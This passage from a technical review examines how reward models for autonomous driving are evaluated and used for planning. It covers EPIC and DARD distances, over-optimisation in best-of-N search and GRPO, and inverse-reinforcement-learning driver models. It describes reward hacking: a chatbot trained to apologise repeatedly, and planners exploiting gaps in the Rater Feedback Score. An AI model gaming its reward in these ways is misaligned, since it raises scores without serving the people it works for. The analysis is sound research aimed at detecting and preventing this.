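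$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

S′ is now a situation that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

They tested both distances in two simulations. One was a robot arm reaching for a target. In the other, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls, which is slightly more like driving among other cars. For each learned reward, they measured how far it was from the true reward, trained a policy on the learned reward and recorded how well the policy did under the true one.

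| Task | How the reward was learned | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Policy's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | From reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm | From preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |
| Bouncing balls | From reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | From preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

For the robot arm, EPIC scored the much worse of two rewards as closer to the true one, while DARD ranked them correctly. For the bouncing balls, EPIC scored a good reward as almost unrelated to the true one. These results favour DARD, but the simulations used a few measurements instead of images. To work with camera images, DARD would need a model that predicts realistic next frames, and Wulfe and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to be an especially hard problem there. They also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when all the steps available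 from a situation have similar rewards, which is common in driving because little changes in a tenth of a second.

A small distance isn't a guarantee either. Gleave and colleagues proved that it limits how much worse one reward's best policy can be under the other, if the data cover the steps those policies take. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of the EPIC type is sound, so the loss can be large relative to the difference between the best and worst policies even when the distance is small.

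The choice of data can reverse a comparison between reward models. When Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distances on the models' training data, the models trained on noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those trained on clean preferences. The models trained on noisy preferences were further away when the distances were measured on the behaviour that the robots learned by optimising the rewards.

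All these measurements need a true reward, which real driving doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human judgements. If the stand-in is within 0.10 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.15 of the stand-in, the new model is within 0.25 of the true reward. But for driving, nobody can measure how far the stand-in is from the true reward.

Their other suggestion is to compare many learned rewards and look for clusters, because a result is more likely to be right if several methods reach it. This only works if the methods have different weaknesses. DrivoR and DriveReward both learn from NAVSIM's rules, so they could agree closely even if both ignored the sideways gap beside the van. A large distance between two rewards is easier to interpret, because if they order the same paths differently, they can't both match one expert's clear preferences.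 The scenes where they disagree most would be good to show to experts.

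## Using the reward to choose or train driving behaviour

A reward model that ranks recorded paths well can still fail once a planner searches for its highest scores, because the search picks out paths the model overrates. *Reward hacking*, or over-optimisation, happens when this search raises the score without improving the driving. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train language models on people's preferences, points out that a reward model must predict existing labels well and also be reliable on the outputs that optimisation reaches.

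*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a chatbot reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training then pushed the chatbot to apologise repeatedly, and the training collapsed. Apologies may have been a harmless cue in the labelled examples, but relying on them became a serious flaw once a system could produce any number of them.

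### The best of 4 and the best of 64

Even small random errors cause trouble when a planner searches. Suppose the true quality of the paths in a scene averages 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a scorer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow a normal distribution, the scorer puts 85% of random pairs in the right order. The planner takes the path with the highest score:

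| Candidates | Average score of the chosen path | Its average true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.15 | 6.92 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 8.62 | 8.10 | 0.52 |

The average overstatement is

$$m_N \times \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where σ_q is the spread in true quality, σ_e is the spread in the errors, and m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws and 2.34 for 64.

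In this example the longer search is still worthwhile because the chosen path is better. But if all the candidates are equally good, the search only picks the one whose score has the largest error in its favour. The overstatement is then 0.51 with 4 candidates and 1.17 with 64, while the true quality stays at 6.

Rare but large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose half the candidate paths end in a crash, and the scorer misses one crash in 50, scoring that path above every safe one. If the misses are independent, the planner chooses a crash in 4% of scenes with 4 candidates and in 48% with 64. In both cases, the scorer ranks the safe path above the crashing one in 98% of pairs. In practice, a scorer that misses one crash will often miss similar ones, so the rate would rise less steeply with the number of candidates, but it would still rise.

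*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in language models. It used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models, called proxies, to imitate it. As optimization for high proxy scores became stronger, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. This happened both when picking the answer with the highest proxy score from many and when training the language model with reinforcement learning.

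More labels raise the peak slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fitted the peak gain in gold score with the formula a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under that formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. Driving datasets are near the bottom of this range, with 1,166 human-labelled test pairs in *DriveCritic* and 479 publicly rated scenes from Waymo.

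### Three tests of increasing strength

The mildest test of a reward in use is to use it to select among paths that a planner has already produced. Restricting the choice to these paths limits the damage the reward can do, but it also limits how much the reward can help if the paths are poor.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test. It changes the planner to produce paths with higher scores, so the planner can reach paths that nobody put on a list. Several recent driving systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of paths for one scene, scores them and makes the above-average ones more likely. Each path's *advantage* sets the direction and strength of the change:

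$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four paths score 9, 7, 7 and 5, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If they score 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99, the advantages are almost the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. So when the sampled paths are equally good, small scoring errors affect the update almost as much as real differences in quality would. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original planner, which limits how much these errors can change it.

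The strongest test is to let the resulting planner control a car, in simulation or on a road, and judge its driving by a measure not used in training. DriveIRL's road trial was closed-loop but had no other planner for comparison. A better design would run the planner from before and after optimisation through the same scenes and ask people which drive they prefer, without telling them which is which. If they preferred the new planner in 120 of 200 independent scenes, the 95% interval would be about 53% to 67%, enough to show a real improvement. Repeating this at several stages of training would show whether people's preference peaks while the reward keeps rising.

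### DriveReward as a chooser

Chen and colleagues used DriveReward in all three settings, but no people judged the closed-loop driving. They first used it to choose among four paths from a planner called AdaThinkDrive. The table compares these choices with the planner's ordinary output and with the best possible choices as measured by PDMS.

| Path used | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
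|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's ordinary output | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| DriveReward's choice | 98.0 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Perfect choice | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.0 |

Using DriveReward to choose among four paths gained 0.2 points out of a possible 2.7. The chosen paths captured most of the available progress but scored lower than the planner's ordinary output on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. We would expect this if DriveReward detects progress more reliably than danger, because a fast path whose danger it misses gets the highest score. It misjudged collisions for 19.4% of paths in its own benchmark, so such paths can't be very rare.

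### DriveReward as a training signal

Reinforcement learning gave larger gains. Chen and colleagues started from three planners that had learned by imitation and trained each one to raise the PDMS that DriveReward predicted. They also trained two of the planners using PDMS from the simulator, which gives a useful comparison:

| Planner | Before | Trained on DriveReward | Trained on PDMS itself |
|---|---|---|---|
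| InternVL3, 2 billion parameters | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 89.1 | 90.7 | not reported |

On the two InternVL3 planners, the learned reward produced slightly more than half the improvement that the rules it imitates produced. That makes it useful in practice where the rules can't run because a map or tracking of road users is missing.

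But the experiment used PDMS both to label the training data for the predicted reward and to measure the result. The gains show that DriveReward reproduced PDMS well enough to be useful, but not that people would prefer the new driving. A planner can raise its PDMS in ways that people would dislike, such as by passing very close to vans without touching them.

The closed-loop test is more independent. Chen and colleagues trained another InternVL3 planner and ran it in Bench2Drive, whose driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. DriveReward had learned from real photographs, but here it also had to handle simulated images.

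| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| Then DriveReward's predicted PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8% | 124.0 | 19.2 |
| Then PDMS from the rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Then PDMS from the rules, plus DriveReward's command-following and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 128.3 | 11.4 |

The learned reward raised the driving score by 11.2 points, about three quarters of the gain from the rules. This is good evidence that it transferred to a new setting and still helps when the car's actions affect what happens next. The two extra scores in the last row added another 2.1 points. DriveReward learned them from other sources, so here it contributed something that PDMS lacks.

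Comfort got worse instead. It fell by more than half with the learned reward and even more with the exact rules, so DriveReward's mistakes can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is PDMS itself, which gives comfort little weight. After training on DriveReward, the planners still scored at least 99.8 out of 100 for comfort on NAVSIM, so this open-loop test didn't reveal the drop. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes more generally that when developers combine safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into one number, training can favour some of these over others, and offline scores can diverge from safety on the road.

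The driving and comfort scores can't show whether the trade was worth making, because that depends on passengers' preferences. Passengers might well accept a rougher ride in exchange for fewer collisions, but they might also find that the car now brakes and swerves unnecessarily.

### Rewards made from people's ratings

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which gives a path credit for being close to ones that people rated highly, brings human judgement into the reward itself. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to drive, then used GRPO with RFS as the reward. Their planner won first place on the leaderboard of Waymo's 2025 competition. Xu and colleagues compare it with AutoVLA, a similar planner from Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, which used GRPO to reduce the distance from the recorded path:

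| | Poutine | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | RFS | Distance from the recorded path |
| Driving data | Waymo and CoVLA | Waymo, nuPlan and nuScenes |
| RFS on Waymo's test scenes | 7.99 | 7.56 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the measure used for testing, and they name the reward signal as the main reason Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning. They also found only a mild relationship between RFS and distance across 19 competition entries, so training a planner to reduce distance does not guarantee a better RFS.

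However, the reward explains little of the difference between the final scores. Poutine scored 7.91 before reinforcement learning on the ratings, so it already had about 0.35 points of its final 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA. The two planners learned from different driving data and from different written explanations of that driving. The data clearly matter. When Poutine was trained without CoVLA, a collection of Japanese driving videos, its score on the validation scenes before reinforcement learning fell from 8.12 to 7.95, about twice the 0.08 points that training on RFS added in the competition. As of 22 May 2025, AutoVLA also had the top RFS on the competition's most challenging scenes, so training on distance didn't prevent good results there.

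A cleaner comparison would train one planner twice on the same data, once with each reward. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, came closer by retraining AutoVLA and three other planners on Waymo's data alone and then optimising them with RFS. AutoVLA's score on held-out scenes rose only from 6.74 to 6.79, so a reward based on ratings is evidently not enough to produce a large gain.

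### How a planner can exploit the ratings

Lu and colleagues identify two ways in which a planner could raise its RFS without driving better. It could let its path wander between the two times that RFS checks, or overfit to whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. Their training reward therefore checks the position at every second from 1 to 5, and uses a weighted average of the scores for all the rated paths instead of the highest score. The weights depend only on the raters' scores, so the planner can't change them by moving its path.

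Their planner, DIAL, also addresses the problem of nearly identical sampled paths. It samples two paths for each of eight intentions, such as slowing down, turning left or changing lanes, and compares all 16. At the delivery van, the group would then probably include both waiting and pulling out, rather than 16 slightly different ways of waiting. The ratings can distinguish between those choices, so the advantages reflect more than small errors.

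Lu and colleagues used 338 of the rated sequences for training and kept 100 for testing. The last column below covers both groups, so most of its scenes were in the planner's training data.

| Planner | Gain on the 100 held-out sequences | Gain on all 438 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 0.52 (7.70 to 8.21) | 1.26 (7.37 to 8.63) |
| Curious-VLA | 0.15 (5.81 to 5.95) | 1.33 (5.83 to 7.16) |

Both planners improved much more on the full set. Curious-VLA improved mostly on scenes whose ratings it had trained on, which suggests that it learned where the highly rated paths were in those scenes rather than what made them good. Judged on the full set alone, it would have seemed the more successful planner.

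DIAL's held-out gain is more convincing, but probably somewhat too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the version of each planner that scored best on the same 100 sequences used to measure the gain. Testing the chosen versions on a third group of sequences would have removed this bias. Versions of DIAL that sampled only one intention per scene reached lower peaks and then declined before training ended, even on the standard RFS. Performance therefore depends on when training stops, and the training reward alone isn't enough to determine the right time.

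Another experiment shows how much the available paths limit what a reward can achieve. Before any reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues drew 128 paths per scene from each of four ordinary planners and used RFS to pick the best of each set. All four averages remained below 8.13, the score of the human drivers' own paths. Sampling across the eight intentions raised the average to 9.14. However, a planner on the road has no ratings to choose with, and a choice made by RFS also benefits from the two loopholes, so this result doesn't mean that DIAL drives better than people.

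Ratings are still a better target than PDMS for learning what people prefer. Rowe and colleagues and Lu and colleagues optimised scores based on trained raters' comparisons of options in real scenes, and tested on scenes outside the training set. But the scoring formula used to evaluate the results had also supplied or inspired the reward. Asking new raters to score the optimised paths directly would show how much of the gain comes from better driving and how much from fitting the formula. This would matter most for paths the original raters never saw.

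### Judging a car by its own reward

An early study shows the circularity in its purest form. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, taught software to steer in the racing game *Assetto Corsa* using only the images on the screen. They had no access to the game's internal measurements, so they needed a reward that worked from the picture:

1. A person drove for about two hours, and a network learned to copy the steering.
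2. A person drove for roughly another hour to supply about 30,000 labelled images. Images with the car in the second lane from the right counted as good, and all others as bad.
3. A reward network learned to predict these labels, reaching 97% accuracy on validation images.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the steering to earn a high reward over about four days of play.

They then measured driving quality by the average output of the same reward network. They acknowledge that this measure assumes the learned reward reliably reflects good driving, which is what a test of the reward needs to establish. If the network wrongly gave high scores to grass that resembled the lane, the software could learn to drive on the grass, and the higher average reward would count as an improvement.

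The labels also define good driving narrowly. A car that left its lane to pass a stopped van would get the lowest score, however carefully it did so. Such cases did not arise in the experiments because there were no other vehicles on the road and a separate controller held the speed at 50 km/h.

Accident counts are a partly independent check. Between the first few rounds of training and the last two thirds, the average number of accidents per 15,000 frames fell from 67 to 44.5. With a safety system that handed control to the original copied steering in dangerous situations, it fell from 47 to 23.3. Accidents weren't part of the reward labels, so the first decline suggests that the software learned to steer better. The safety system, as well as the reward, contributed to the lower numbers in the second case.

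Hilleli and El-Yaniv also trained a weaker reward network on a fifth of the labels, which reached 66% accuracy. They trained steering with this weaker reward and used the full reward network to score it. It scored much worse than steering trained with the full reward. The evaluation is less circular for the weaker reward, because the scores came from a different network, but the steering trained with the full reward was still scored by the same network that trained it.

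Current work often has a milder version of the same problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained their planner, EMPlan, on NAVSIM's checks and ran its main test on the same benchmark. EMPlan's reward adds the logarithms of the scores for collisions, drivable area and the remaining checks, which prevents good progress from making up for a likely collision. If the predicted chance of avoiding a collision falls to 0.01, for example, its logarithm is −4.6, too large a penalty for progress to offset. Testing on NAVSIM can show that this reduces collisions under NAVSIM's rules, but not whether those rules miss something.

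### Testing an inferred reward against real drivers

Some automated vehicles predict how nearby drivers will respond by assuming that those drivers maximise a reward inferred through inverse reinforcement learning. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt one such model from an earlier study and checked whether maximising its reward reproduces what real drivers do.

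The researchers took all 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways. For each lane change, they fitted separate weights on four features: speed, lane position, distance from the road's edge and closeness to other cars. The fitting failed in 41% of cases. For the other 3,279, they put a simulated driver in the same starting position and let it maximise the fitted reward. This test favoured the simulated driver, because it faced the same scene that its reward came from and knew exactly where the surrounding cars would go.

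| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the real driver had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

Only 40.2% of the simulated drivers chose the right manoeuvre, and even those left less room when changing lanes. They were on average 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for real drivers.

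The collisions show how a reward can explain a recording and still produce bad driving. The model surrounds every car with a penalty zone of fixed size, and fitting can change only the penalty's weight. Suppose a real driver avoids a collision by moving left into a gap that overlaps another car's zone. The model can explain this only with a small penalty, which implies that the driver cares little about collisions. When the simulated driver maximises the resulting reward, it stays in its lane because entering the zone still lowers the reward. It then catches up with the vehicle ahead, and the penalty is too small to make it brake.

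Some of these collisions might not have shown up in the average distance from the human's path, so Siebinga and colleagues first checked which manoeuvre the model chose, then measured how closely it matched the human's timing and gaps.

The result applies to this particular reward, not to inverse reinforcement learning in general. Each simulated driver learned from one lane change and planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which makes the benefit of overtaking hard to capture. Siebinga and colleagues expect more recordings to help only slightly, because the main fault is in the features. They suggest replacing the fixed zone with a measure such as time to collision.

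Passengers don't always prefer realistic driving, and some might have been happy to stay behind the vehicle in front, as 18.1% of the simulated drivers did. But the 41.7% that crashed or left the road failed by any standard, and those failures can be identified without knowing the true reward.
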